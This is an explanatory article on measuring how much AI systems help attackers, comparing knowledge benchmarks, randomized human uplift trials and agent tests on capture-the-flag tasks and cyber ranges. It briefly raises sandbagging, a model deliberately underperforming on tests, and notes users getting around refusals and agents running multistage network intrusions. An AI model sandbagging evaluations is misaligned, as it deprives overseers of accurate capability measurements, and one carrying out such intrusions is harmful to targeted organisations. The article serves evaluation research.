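# Measuring AI execution uplift: end-to-end agent tests compared with knowledge tests and human trials

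## Two kinds of help and the tests that measure them

In AI safety, uplift is how much more an actor can achieve with an AI system than without it. The term is used mostly in the study of misuse, where the actor is a would-be attacker whose aim is a cyberattack or a weapon. Developers and outside researchers try to measure uplift before a model's release because the result affects which safeguards the model needs. They disagree on how to measure it, largely because an AI system can help an attacker in two quite different ways.

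Suppose someone with little technical training wants a confidential file from a company's network. He asks a chatbot how to break in, and it tells him to gain access to one machine, work from there to the machine that holds the file, and copy the file out. He then has to do all of this himself. When a step fails, he must notice the failure, describe it well enough to get useful advice, and try again. He may give up at any point.

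Suppose the same person instead gives the same goal to an AI system that can operate a computer. He types a sentence and waits while the system attempts the stages, reads the results, and either produces the file or fails.

The first version is information uplift, where the gain comes from what the model tells a person, who then does the work. The second is execution uplift, where the gain comes from the AI system doing the work itself. The two gains can differ widely even for the same person and underlying model. His own skill limits what he can do with advice but hardly matters once he has handed the job over. A model that explains every stage well may still fail when it has to carry out fifty steps in a row.

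### Uplift as a difference and as a ratio

Both kinds of uplift have the same arithmetic. As a difference, uplift is

P(success | actor with AI) − P(success | same actor without AI)

and as a ratio it is

P(success | actor with AI) ÷ P(success | same actor without AI).

The second term in each is the counterfactual baseline, the stated condition without the AI system that the tester compares the result with. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) propose the ratio as the primary metric. It is easy to read (1 means no help, 5 means a fivefold gain), and they argue that because it has no units, it allows comparison between studies that score different things.

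The ratio and the difference can each mislead when used alone. Suppose an AI system raises a novice's chance of getting the file from 1% to 4%, and a practised intruder's chance from 50% to 80%. The novice gains more by the ratio (4 against 1.6), but the intruder gains ten times as much by the difference (30 percentage points against 3). The ratio makes the novice's gain look alarming, although he still fails 96% of the time, while the difference makes it look negligible, which it may not be if there are many novices. Neither measure accounts for the number of people who might try. If 10,000 novices and 100 practised intruders each tried once, the AI system would add 300 successes among the novices and 30 among the intruders.

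The ratio also has a ceiling. An actor who succeeds half the time unaided can never show a ratio above 2. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest planning a study's size around the smallest effect that would be a safety concern, such as a ratio of 5. If the measure is a probability of success, an attacker whose unaided chance is above 20% can't reach that ratio, so a cut-off of 5 would never flag competent attackers, however much the model helped them.

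The ratio is unstable when the success rate without AI is low. If one person in a group of 100 succeeds without AI, one more lucky success would halve the ratio from 4 to 2. When the rate without AI is zero, the ratio becomes infinite, and Vaccaro and colleagues treat that as a sign of a novel capability that needs the closest scrutiny. That seems right if the true chance of success without AI is zero, but this is hard to know from a small trial. If 20 people each have a 1% chance, none will succeed in about four out of five such trials. Publishing the success rates with and without AI, and the number of people in each group, removes most of these problems.

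### Four kinds of test

In a knowledge test, a model answers a set of questions and the tester scores its answers against known ones to get a percentage correct. Vaccaro and colleagues describe a close variant in which Google asked specialists to judge whether two of its Gemini models could accurately answer 50 adversarial questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Such a test covers what a model could tell someone, but it gives no uplift figure because no one attempts an attack with the model's help.

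In a human uplift trial, experimenters give the same task to people with and without AI access and compare their results. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a trial from Amazon in which non-experts wrote attack plans for an assigned scenario. Participants in the biology part needed at least one completed college-level course in the life sciences but no completed major or minor in them. One group planned with a search engine and no model on the first day, then revised its plans with the model on the second. Another group only planned without the model, and a third had the model from the start. Specialists who did not know which group a plan came from graded it for accuracy, completeness and each step's chance of success.

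That design yields two estimates. The first, which Gupta and colleagues call generative uplift, is the gain in making a plan from scratch. It compares the plans of the group that started with the model against all the first-day plans written without it. The second, revisionist uplift, is the gain in improving an existing plan. It compares the first group's second-day plans with its own first-day plans. No group revised its plans on the second day without the model, so this estimate also includes any improvement that came from a second day of thinking. In both comparisons, graders score written plans that nobody carries out.

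The remaining two tests need an agent. A language model by itself takes in text and produces text. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it can act, see the result and act again. The software that runs this loop is called the scaffold. It gives the model the goal and a list of tools, runs the commands the model writes, returns the output, and usually keeps a record so that early findings are still available hours later. The model reads and writes text on every turn of the loop, and developers count this text in tokens (a token is a word or a piece of one). Testers set a token budget, which limits how many tokens the model may read and write in one attempt. If the budget runs out before the agent finishes, the attempt ends and counts as a failure, even if the agent had only one step left.

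So a score on an agent test measures a model with a particular scaffold and budget. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* treats a one-time measurement as a lower bound on a model's capability, because better scaffolds and better ways of drawing out performance may follow. The same caution applies to trials with people. Vaccaro and colleagues list scaffolding and extra computation among the conditions that an uplift study should fix in advance and, where possible, vary.

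A capture-the-flag (CTF) task is a self-contained security exercise that the agent solves by retrieving a hidden string from a target system. The format comes from competitions between human security specialists. The tester checks whether the agent submitted the right string, so the result of any single task is hard to dispute. The share of tasks the agent solves is its solve rate. OpenAI reported solve rates of 27% for GPT-5 and 76% for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025).

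A cyber range is a simulated network of several machines on which an agent can attempt a whole attack chain, the ordered stages an attacker must complete to reach the objective. Some ranges start the agent with a foothold, which is access to one machine inside the network. The tester scores either how many stages the agent completed or whether it reached the end. Unlike the parts of a CTF, the stages of a range depend on each other, so an agent that fails at the second stage never gets to try the fifth.

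Scores on multistage tests also depend on which safeguards are switched on. Anthropic ran Claude Opus 5.5 five times on each of the 10 multistage challenges in CyScenarioBench. According to Help Net Security's *Anthropic loosens Claude’s cyber restrictions for verified defenders* (2026), the model completed 34 of the 50 attempts under the settings for approved security testers and none under the default settings, which blocked every attempt at the first prompt. The result under the tester settings is the better measure of what the model can do, while the default result better reflects what an ordinary customer can get from it by asking directly.

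Neither a CTF nor a range includes a comparison with an unaided person. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend that an uplift study include at least three conditions: people alone, the AI system alone, and people with the AI system. Agent tests cover only the AI system alone. Estimating execution uplift from them requires assuming that a person who hands over the goal does at least as well as the agent alone, which is plausible if the person can set the agent up and then doesn't interfere. It also requires an estimate of the person's chance of success without the agent.

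Suppose the agent succeeds in 30% of attempts by itself, a novice using the agent also succeeds in 30%, and the novice alone succeeds in 1%. The novice's uplift is 29 percentage points, or a ratio of 30. Vaccaro and colleagues also define a synergy ratio, which divides the success rate of the person and AI together by the better of their separate rates. Here it is 1, because the novice added nothing to the agent's success rate. A researcher studying how well people and models work together would therefore find little to report, even though the agent greatly increased the novice's chance of success.

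### How developers word their thresholds

The choice of test matters because developers tie safeguards to capability thresholds, which they word in two ways. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), a model that reaches the High level in a field needs strong safeguards before deployment. A model that reaches the Critical level also needs them during development, and OpenAI commits to halting further development if it has not yet specified adequate safeguards.

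For biology and chemistry, a model reaches OpenAI's High threshold if it can give "meaningful counterfactual assistance" to novices that enables them to create known threats. OpenAI defines a novice as anyone with a basic relevant technical background, and it sets the baseline at the tools available in 2021. A human uplift trial measures almost exactly this kind of help, because it compares what people can do with the model and without it. A perfect score on a biology knowledge test would not settle whether a model reaches High, since the threshold depends on what novices manage to do with the answers.

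The cyber levels instead describe what the model itself can do. A model reaches High if it removes bottlenecks to scaling cyber operations, for instance by automating them end to end against "reasonably hardened targets". It reaches Critical if, with tools, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems "without human intervention", or if it can devise and execute a novel attack on hardened targets from a high-level goal. In that last case a person supplies only the goal, so a trial that compared people with and without a chatbot would provide little evidence of the model's ability.

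The two kinds of help do not divide neatly between biology and computing. OpenAI's Critical level for biology covers both kinds: a model reaches it by enabling an expert to develop a highly dangerous new threat, or by completing the full production cycle of a threat by itself when connected to laboratory equipment. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, which explains how OpenAI meets Californian and European law, describes the middle cyber tier as "substantial capability uplift to small organizations" by means that include automating whole operations, so "uplift" there refers to execution uplift.

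These wordings may change. In May 2026 OpenAI (2026) described the Preparedness Framework, whose second version dates from April 2025, as still the foundation of its approach. By August 18 the company was rewriting it, according to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026). OpenAI had already used the existing levels to decide how to handle Astra, then an unreleased model. When preliminary evaluations could not rule out the Critical cyber level, the company paused Astra activities that did not meet its stricter security requirements, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026).

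On September 1 OpenAI concluded that Astra met the level. Its *Path to Astra* explains this as the ability to find and exploit unknown flaws across many well-protected systems "without a person guiding each step". That is looser than "without human intervention", because it allows a person to guide some of the steps. OpenAI may have meant it only as a plain-language summary, but a tester would need to design a different experiment for each phrase.

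Anthropic's wording has changed faster. Its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 on July 8, the fifth version in under five months. In version 3.1, from April, Anthropic set both of its chemical and biological weapons thresholds at systems that could "significantly help" people. It set its threshold for automated research at systems that could "fully automate" or dramatically accelerate the work of large research teams. The table of thresholds had no row for cyberattacks.

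In May, Anthropic (2026) revised its threshold for novel weapons to match the threat it had in mind more closely. According to ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an entry on a site that tracks companies' terms, the criterion changed from whether a model can assist expert-backed teams to whether it can substitute for world-leading specialists, which Anthropic calls a clarification. If that account is accurate, the new criterion falls between the two kinds of uplift, because a model that replaces the specialist does much of the team's thinking but someone still has to do the laboratory work.

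### Three positions

Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should test what people gain from using a model. In their view, harm happens through people who use models, and a score for the model alone leaves out what those people could already do and what they would do with the output.

Others would test what the agent completes, and OpenAI's cyber levels are based on something like this. If the system can carry out the attack, the user's skill no longer limits the outcome, so a trial that records how novices do with advice measures the wrong constraint.

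A more sceptical position is to trust neither a well-graded plan nor an agent's success until the test includes a defended target, with people or monitoring software that watch for intrusions and respond to them. Grading a plan involves no resistance, and an unguarded simulated network offers very little. OpenAI's cyber thresholds specify hardened targets, so on this view success against an unhardened target doesn't establish whether a model has reached them.

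## The case for measuring what a person gains

Some attacks require a person to do much of the work, however capable the model is. The standard example is a weapon that requires laboratory work, because a language model can explain how to handle the equipment but can't physically handle it. Researchers who favour human trials conclude that the risk in such cases depends on what a particular person manages to do with the model's help, so a tester has to watch people use the model.

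Vaccaro and colleagues contrast measuring what a person gains with red-teaming, in which specialists try to make a model produce harmful content. They point out that red-teaming ends once the content appears, so nobody learns whether a user could act on it, and that reports rarely cover what the same user could have done with a search engine. A user may fail because he misreads a correct answer or trusts a wrong one. But a persistent user may get further than the model's answers alone would suggest, by combining them with videos, textbooks and weeks of practice.

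A trial with people can take months, so developers rely heavily on automatically graded question sets, which are quicker to run. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk*, found that these made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological risk evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A model can't pass on knowledge it doesn't have, so if a tester can establish that it lacks what an attacker would need, there is little reason to run the trial.

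### Screening the model's knowledge

The best-known early knowledge test is the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy, or WMDP. *The WMDP Benchmark* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2024) presents 4,157 multiple-choice questions on biology, chemistry and computer security. Each has four options, so random guessing scores about 25%.

Academics and technical consultants wrote the questions. They began with threat models, which describe the stages an attacker would have to complete. For cyberattacks, these ran from gathering information about a target to what the attacker does once inside. The writers then drafted questions about things an attacker might need to know at each stage. Publishing the most dangerous knowledge would have helped attackers, so they chose knowledge that comes before it, is closely related to it or forms one component of it. At least two experts from different organisations checked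 every question, and the team removed sensitive and export-controlled material. The set cost more than $200,000 to produce.

WMDP is now mostly of historical interest. Ho and Berg found that by June 2025, leading models scored close to the maximum on it and on most other public biology question sets. They also thought many of its questions resembled a science quiz more than practical work. One reason may be that Li and colleagues built the test partly to check whether developers could make a model "unlearn" dangerous knowledge without losing its general abilities.

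The Virology Capabilities Test (VCT), from SecureBio, an organisation that tests AI models for biological risk, is harder. It has 322 questions, many with images. In most of them, the person or model taking the test has to work out why an experiment went wrong. The questions are meant to test knowledge that people pick up at the bench and can't easily look up. They leave out overtly hazardous material and general laboratory methods, which aren't specific to virology.

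Test-takers on the VCT must select all the correct statements in a list, and get no credit for a partly correct selection. If a question has five statements and a virologist judges each one correctly 80% of the time, she gets the whole question right about a third of the time. This scoring helps explain why expert virologists with internet access averaged 22.1% on questions in their own specialisms, a figure that Ho and Berg take from the test's developers.

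Models have since passed the experts by a wide margin. In April 2026 SecureBio tested a pre-release version of GPT-5.5, which scored 52.0%, higher than any expert who had taken the test, though the experts often answer only some of the questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro was the only earlier model to outscore all of them. In mid-2026 GPT-5.6 Sol scored about 54%, according to SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report*. The model also beat every expert on World-Class Bio, a set of open questions on subjects that only a handful of specialists know well, with a score of 68%.

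The best of these models gets almost half the questions wrong, so the VCT can still measure improvement. But its human baseline is no longer higher than the models' scores. If a future model scores 70%, a tester will know that it has improved, but not what the improvement would allow a user to do.

### What a low score rules out

A knowledge screen assumes that a model needs certain knowledge to give an attacker useful information, and that a model with this knowledge will do well on a good test of it. If both are true, a model that does badly can't give much information uplift. Doing well doesn't show that a model can give much uplift, though. Li and colleagues make both points about WMDP. They say that a model with a low score probably lacks the knowledge to help, but that one with a high score may still be unable to combine what it knows into the sequence of steps that a weapon requires.

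A model that scores low on a knowledge test may still be able to help someone cause harm. It may have refused questions it could have answered. Claude Opus 4 refused more than 90% of the questions in SecureBio's test on human pathogens, but did better than GPT-5.5 on the few it answered. Users can sometimes get around refusals, so SecureBio also calculates a score for the answered questions only. Vaccaro and colleagues raise the possibility of sandbagging, in which a model deliberately underperforms during a test. Li and colleagues criticised earlier private evaluations for covering only a few routes to harm, because a model could fail them and still help with a different route.

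A high score proves little because the test removes most of the difficulties a user would face. A specialist has already worked out what to ask and phrased it in the right technical terms, and nobody has to spot errors in the answers or put them into practice. The score also doesn't show whether the user could have learned the same thing elsewhere. Ho and Berg call a strong result "highly ambiguous" for these reasons, although they thought beating experts on the VCT made a real gain for amateurs more plausible.

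That seems right, but the ambiguity now applies to every leading model. A screen is useful when some models test negative. It can still clear a small model, or one whose developer has removed dangerous knowledge. But a frontier model in 2026 almost always tests positive on the biology screen, so the tester needs another way to find out what people can do with the answers.

### How a trial isolates the model's contribution

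Human uplift trials use a design from medicine in which researchers randomly assign participants to groups, called arms. If participants chose their own arm, the most motivated might all choose the one with AI access, and the effect of their motivation would look like uplift. Random assignment spreads such differences across the arms, including differences nobody thought to measure, and tends to do so more evenly in larger trials.

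The main example is the trial that Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) report in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. (An LLM is a large language model, the kind behind chatbots.) An independent statistician assigned participants to groups using a program that drew on a public source of random numbers. The team had registered in advance which numbers the program would use, so no one could repeat the draw until it gave a convenient split.

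One arm had LLMs and the internet, while the control arm had the internet alone, so the comparison excludes whatever a novice could have found with a search engine. To keep the control arm free of AI, Hong and colleagues blocked chatbots and AI-written search summaries on the devices and the network. They also blocked email and messaging, and participants could read discussion forums but not post on them. Four of the 76 people in the control arm still reported occasional AI use, but leaving them out did not change any conclusion.

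A trial result holds only for the kind of person who took part, so researchers have to choose which skill level to test. Hong and colleagues accepted people with at most two weeks of hands-on experience in the relevant laboratory methods. In most of its fields, the Amazon trial by Gupta and colleagues excluded both complete beginners and people with real expertise. Results for novices may not carry over to more skilled users, who can ask sharper questions and reject bad answers. SecureBio's specialists thought GPT-5.6 Sol gave experts meaningful help with sensitive tasks, but they based this on their own work with the model, without a comparison group.

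Blinding means keeping the assignments from people whose expectations might affect the result. Participants know whether they have a chatbot, but the people who assess their work don't have to. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, two couriers who took no part in the assessment collected the samples, and the team mixed samples from both arms before evaluating them. Blinding mattered because, after the trial had ended, the team lowered the success threshold for one task to account for limits on the materials it had supplied. The change would have been hard to defend if the team had known which arm would benefit, but the team made it before unblinding.

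Researchers also name a primary endpoint, the one outcome on which they will judge the trial, before they see the data. Otherwise, they could measure twenty outcomes and report only the one that favoured their view. The endpoint must be able to register the effect they are looking for, which a ceiling on the uplift ratio can prevent. Ho and Berg noticed that, in its trial of Claude Opus 4, Anthropic set a threshold of five times an internet-only baseline of 25%, or 125%, without saying whether the scale went above 100%.

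### Novices in a laboratory

Hong and colleagues ran their trial in a physical laboratory from June to August 2025. They recruited 153 people, mostly undergraduates, and assigned 77 to the LLM arm and 76 to the internet arm. Participants could attend up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled a laboratory workflow that worries biosecurity specialists. The researchers gave them objectives but no instructions, so they had to work out a method, choose materials from an inventory that included irrelevant items, and learn to use the equipment. They could attempt each task as often as they liked.

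The LLM arm could use any model from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including those released during the trial. The developers' safety classifiers, which block dangerous requests, were off. Everyone had received four hours of training in using LLMs before random assignment, so the two arms started with similar preparation.

The primary endpoint was completion of the three core tasks. Four people in the LLM arm (5.2%) completed all three, compared with five in the internet arm (6.6%). The ratio of the two rates is 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with anything from a 76% reduction in the success rate to a 2.6-fold increase. With only nine successes in total, the interval couldn't have been much narrower.

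The results for individual tasks, however, slightly favor the LLM arm. It had the higher success rate in four of the five tasks, but none of the differences was statistically significant among all participants. The clearest difference was on one of the core tasks, where 68.8% of the LLM arm succeeded compared with 55.3% of the internet arm. People in the LLM arm also completed that task about six days sooner. Among the 128 participants who attended at least 35 sessions, the success rates on this task were 79.7% and 62.5%, a statistically significant difference. This is weaker evidence than it looks because the analysis leaves out people who dropped out after random assignment and is one of several comparisons.

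Hong and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to all five tasks together. They estimated that LLM access would multiply a novice's chance of success on a typical task of this kind by 1.42 (95% credible interval 0.74 to 2.62), with a probability of about 86% that the true effect is positive. For the three core tasks, the estimate was 1.32. They chose this analysis after seeing how few people had finished, so it deserves less weight than the primary endpoint. LLM access most likely gives a small benefit, but it is quite possible that it gives none.

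The team also divided four of the tasks into smaller steps and recorded how far each person got. The LLM arm had the higher completion rate at 21 of 22 steps. These are not 21 independent results, because if more people in one arm start a task, that arm is likely to be ahead at each later step too. An analysis of how far each person progressed put the probability of a positive effect between 81% and 96%, depending on the task. The models seem to have helped novices start tasks and keep going, but not to have much increased the number who finished.

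Models that beat experts on written tests helped so little partly because they gave bad advice. In a core task that depended on choosing the right materials, they often recommended the wrong ones. The LLM arm submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the internet arm, but its requests were correct about as often. A knowledge test with complete questions and fixed answers had not exposed this weakness.

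Hong and colleagues suggest that novices may not recognise an incomplete answer or know what to ask next, and that some manual skills are easier to learn from a demonstration than from text. Both arms rated YouTube as more helpful than any single LLM. Two fifths of the LLM arm never uploaded an image to a model. Over the trial, participants with LLMs came to see them as less useful, while those without became more convinced that LLMs would have helped.

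People who used the models more did no better on the one task where the team checked this. But participants chose how much to use the models, and those who were struggling may have asked more questions. That could hide a real benefit, so more practice with LLMs might still help.

The trial may also overestimate or underestimate a real attacker's chances. The researchers supplied a fully equipped laboratory and the materials, simplified some of the work, and did not ask anyone to combine the separate tasks into one continuous project. A real attacker would have to solve all of those problems, but might have more than eight weeks and a stronger motive than a student paid by the hour.

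An earlier pilot shows how much task difficulty matters. In *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory*, Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues (2025) randomly divided ten Los Alamos National Laboratory employees with no laboratory experience into two groups of five. One group had the internet, and the other had the internet and OpenAI's o1 model. On the first attempt, three people with the model and one without it completed the three-day task. After a second attempt, the totals rose to four with the model and three without it. Laboratory analysis confirmed the intended product for three of the four with the model and two of the three without it.

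Those totals alone are not evidence of uplift. Seven of the ten people finished, and splitting the ten at random would put at least four of those seven in the AI group half the time. An expert also helped participants who got stuck, which probably raised the success rate in both groups.

Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded that their task had been too easy, since a trial can't detect much uplift if most people succeed without AI. They recommended tasks that almost nobody in the control group can complete. Hong and colleagues' core workflow came close to meeting that condition, but so few people finished it in either arm that the comparison was very imprecise. A task on which a fair number of people fail at different points would avoid both problems. Scoring separate stages, which both teams recommend, can provide some of that benefit when a task turns out to be too hard.

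### Written plans in four fields

Most human trials ask participants to write a plan rather than do laboratory work. An early example, the RAND Corporation's 2024 red-team study, found no statistically significant difference in viability between biological attack plans written with an LLM and those written with the internet alone. Gupta and colleagues, from Amazon and the consultancy Nemesys Insights, later ran a much larger study, with 527 participants, that compared chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear scenarios.

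Each field had the same three groups as the biology part, which differed in whether and when they could use the model. Gupta and colleagues tried to give the groups similar prior experience with language models, which by itself controls only for differences in that experience. Each participant received a profile of an imagined attacker, a target and a fixed budget. At least two technical specialists and two specialists in how violent groups operate then graded every plan blind.

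The team set a demanding definition of "material uplift" in advance. The model had to improve at least one measure of plan quality by 10% or more of its scale, such as one point on a 0-to-10 scale. The improvement had to be statistically significant after correction for the number of comparisons, and it had to appear both when the model helped create a plan and when it helped revise one.

Only the radiological field met this standard. The specialists also judged whether the model's instructions were as good as an expert teacher's, and those ratings look quite different:

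| Field | Rated expert-level or better | Material uplift |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical | 69% | No |
| Biological | 19% | No |
| Radiological | 68% | Yes |
| Nuclear | 26% | No |

The chemical and radiological rows show that the model's instructions were about equally good in both fields, but they raised the quality of the plans enough to count only in the radiological scenario. This is the strongest evidence from the study that a tester can't infer uplift from the quality of a model's answers. Participants in the chemical scenario may have been able to find more of what they needed through a search engine, or they may have made poorer use of the advice. The scores do not distinguish between these explanations.

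The three negative results also need some caution, because the definition makes it easy to miss a real effect. In the chemical field, the model improved the operational side of existing plans, such as avoiding detection, but the field as a whole still counted as negative. Vaccaro and colleagues argue that safety research should have the opposite bias, because missing a dangerous effect is worse than raising a false alarm. They think strict corrections for multiple comparisons can hide real risks, so they want researchers to publish the uncorrected results as well. That seems the better policy for decisions about safeguards, provided that someone follows up the alarms.

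AI help can also affect creating a plan and revising one differently. In at least one field, Gupta and colleagues found statistically significant changes in opposite directions for the two tasks, so a study that tested only one would have given a misleading picture of that field. Which task matters more depends on the attacker, since someone who already has a workable plan has little need for help writing one from scratch.

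Even the radiological result is based on grades for written plans. Gupta and colleagues acknowledge that the estimated chances of success are projections, and say that testing them directly would be unethical. The laboratory trial suggests that a good plan could greatly overstate what its writer can do, since participants could often get instructions from an LLM but still failed at the work.

In response to the radiological finding, Amazon trained the model not to give the kinds of help that had produced the uplift and updated its content filter. A second round of testing used the same criteria, and the model no longer exceeded them.

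### Cost, sample size and ageing models

Trials like these are expensive and slow. Romero-Severson and colleagues estimate that designing one, getting ethical approval, running it and interpreting the results can take weeks to months, and they accept that nobody can do this for every new model. Ho and Berg suggest running trials at regular intervals instead, perhaps every six months. Romero-Severson and colleagues propose running one or a few large trials, identifying exactly where the AI helps or misleads people, and turning those situations into tests that can be run on any later model.

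Vaccaro and colleagues propose to predict uplift from knowledge tests and other benchmarks, using past trials to set the weights:

U ≈ β₁B₁ + β₂B₂ + … + βₙBₙ

Here U is the uplift ratio, each B is a model's score on one benchmark, and each β is the weight of that benchmark. With this formula, developers would need a new trial only as a spot check or when the predicted uplift passed a set limit. But the formula needs many comparable trials with different models, and there are only a few, with different tasks and different kinds of participants. The benchmark scores also tend to rise together, which makes it hard to tell which of them predict uplift. The chemical and radiological results suggest that the formula would at least need separate weights for each field.

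Low statistical power is a more serious objection. A trial's power is its chance of detecting a real effect of a given size. Hong and colleagues planned for success rates of about 19% without LLMs and 40% with them. The actual rates were so much lower that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. A sceptic can fairly say that the trial would probably have missed a moderate effect.

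How much this matters depends on how large an effect would be a concern. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend a 95% chance of detecting the smallest such effect, and use a fivefold gain as their example. With the internet arm's 6.6% as the baseline, the usual approximation is that a trial needs about 45 people per arm to meet that standard for a fivefold gain and about 440 per arm for a doubling. The trial by Hong and colleagues was therefore large enough to detect a fivefold gain, and its confidence interval, which ends at 2.62, is fairly good evidence against one for those novices and those models. The trial provides much less evidence about a doubling, which could still matter if many people were trying.

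Romero-Severson and colleagues would instead give up on statistical power altogether. They argue that people vary so much in aptitude and motivation that researchers should aim for a detailed record of how participants use the AI system and where they go wrong. They defend this partly by saying that regulators and developers don't currently need a single yes-or-no answer from these studies. That claim is hard to reconcile with thresholds such as OpenAI's High level, which a model either reaches or doesn't. Developers can use detailed observation to work out which kind of help to block, but they still need an estimate of how much the model helps.

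The remaining objection is that the models are out of date by the time the results are published. Hong and colleagues published in February 2026, about six months after their last session. Their participants got access to GPT-5 only in the final weeks and used none of the models that SecureBio tested in 2026. Hong and colleagues say that later systems make fewer errors in some of the work where their participants got bad advice, and that people may become better at using AI systems. They see their estimate as a baseline for repeated testing.

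Positive trial results stay useful longer than negative ones. If a trial finds that an old model gave people substantial help, a stronger successor with the same safeguards probably gives at least as much. But a negative result becomes less reassuring with each new model, and most of the published laboratory evidence is negative or inconclusive. Hong and colleagues warn against using their results to estimate the worst case, or what people could achieve with additional software built around the models, such as tools that automate laboratory work.

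## The case for testing whether an agent completes the attack itself

At each stage of an attack on a computer network, the attacker types commands and reads the output, and a model with suitable tools can do both. Nobody has to understand the model's advice and carry it out, the step at which many novices in the laboratory trial failed. People who favour agent tests therefore argue that once a system can complete every stage, the knowledge of the operator (the person who sets the agent's goal) no longer limits the outcome, so testers should measure how often the system reaches the objective by itself.

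The argument depends on the word "every". An attack succeeds only if all of its stages do, so

P(success) = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

where each p is the chance that whoever performs a stage gets through it, given that the earlier stages succeeded. Take a chain of ten stages and an agent with a 95% chance at each. If the agent performs all ten, it completes about 60% of its attempts. If it can perform only nine and leaves the last to a novice with a 10% chance, the figure is about 6%. A list of separate skills would make the two agents look almost the same, but the novice is ten times as likely to succeed with one as with the other.

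If a person must still complete one hard stage of the attack, a trial with people is a sensible way to measure how often they succeed at it. Once the agent completes that stage too, the person's skill is no longer a factor when the stages' success rates are multiplied together. The person still needs a target, some money, access to a capable model and enough know-how to start the agent, but may be able to buy or download much of that. Testers run the whole chain instead of multiplying scores from separate tasks because the product is only a rough guide to real agents, which can retry a failed stage or look for a way around it.

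### Capability and uplift

Critics object that an agent test measures capability rather than uplift, because uplift is a comparison of two success rates and the test provides at most one. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which often tests models before release, ran the most demanding public test in late 2026. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI’s hardened cyber range* points out that this test did not measure how much the models could help a human attacker.

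In its review of the public evidence on Anthropic's Claude Mythos models, the research organisation Epoch AI describes another argument from sceptics: GPT-5.5 matched Mythos Preview on a range of cyber benchmarks, yet no catastrophe followed its launch. This is some evidence against the most alarming interpretations of the benchmarks. But safeguards may have stopped the people who tried to misuse the model, or few may have tried. In either case, the model could still have given a determined user a great deal of help.

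The operator's uplift, as a difference, is roughly

U = s × c − b

where c is the rate at which the agent completes the attack, s is the chance that the operator gets the agent running against the target without a safeguard stopping it, and b is his own chance of success without it. An agent test measures c. For someone who has never broken into a network, b is close to zero when the chain is long, so c is most of what a tester needs to know about him, apart from the safeguards. For a professional, b may be high enough to make U small or even negative. He may still save days of work or attack many targets at once, but a difference between success rates will not register that.

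So the objection is strong for skilled attackers and fairly weak for novices. The formula also assumes that the operator leaves the agent alone. A skilled operator might get an agent past the one stage it fails, so a completion rate of zero does not rule out uplift for that operator. A high completion rate is strong evidence that the system can do the work, but a low one mainly rules out a novice succeeding by handing over the whole job. Knowledge tests, by contrast, are most informative when the score is low.

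### One run from start to finish

AISI's cyber range "The Last Ones" is an example of an agent test. It simulates a corporate network of several machines and divides the attack into 32 steps, grouped into nine milestones. The objective is to steal sensitive data from a protected internal database, according to *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation* (2026), a study of how test results change with the amount of computation a model may use. The machines are virtual, so testers can restore the network to the same state before each run.

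The agent begins with a foothold, so the test leaves out the work of getting in. Other tests start the agent at different points, and a completion rate is hard to interpret without knowing where the agent started. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* (2026) describes two scenarios on a single range. In one, the agent starts at an ordinary workstation with few privileges and faces nine subtasks. In the other, it starts with administrative control of an intermediate machine and faces ten. Experts defined the subtasks, which in both scenarios include cleaning up after the attack.

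For The Last Ones, the scaffold gives the model a standard set of security-testing software and some specialist tools. At each turn, the model writes brief reasoning and a command. An early command might check which other machines are within reach. The agent can move towards the next milestone if the output is useful, but has to work out what went wrong if the command fails.

Even this simple loop requires the model to write commands in the format the scaffold expects, or the scaffold cannot run them. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* left GPT-4o-mini out of some settings because it could not do this. An older model can therefore fail before it uses any of its knowledge of security.

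Long runs also create a memory problem. A model can read only a limited amount of text at once, and a range produces far more than that over several hours. The scaffold for The Last Ones therefore uses context compaction, which replaces older parts of the record with a shorter version. If the shorter version omits something the agent found, the agent may have to find it again.

Each run of The Last Ones has a budget of up to 100 million tokens. An agent can use that many because the model typically rereads its working record at every turn, even if it then writes only one line. *Where Cyber Agents Struggle* uses 45,000 tokens as a reference figure for a single call to the model, counting both what it reads and what it writes. At that rate, 100 million tokens would cover about 2,200 calls. A limit on each call, unlike a limit on the run, can cut off one action or one attempt to recover from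 an error while much of the total remains unspent.

Testers record which steps the agent completes and how many tokens it has used by then. They can therefore use one set of long runs to estimate what the agent would have achieved with a smaller token budget, assuming it would have behaved the same way. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against tokens used, alongside the number of runs that reach the end. These two scores can differ on which model looks more dangerous. Testers repeat the run, usually between five and fifteen times, because the same model may take a different path each time.

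### Task suites and the 80% time horizon

A full cyber range is slow to build, so most agent testing uses suites of shorter tasks. Cybench, which Stanford researchers published in 2024, collected 40 tasks from four capture-the-flag competitions. CVE-Bench, from 2025, tests whether agents can exploit 40 publicly known, critical flaws in web applications.

AISI has its own suite of capture-the-flag tasks at four levels, from technical non-expert to expert. No model could complete an expert-level task before April 2025. A year later, Mythos Preview succeeded in 73% of its attempts at that level, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. Each attempt had a budget of up to 50 million tokens.

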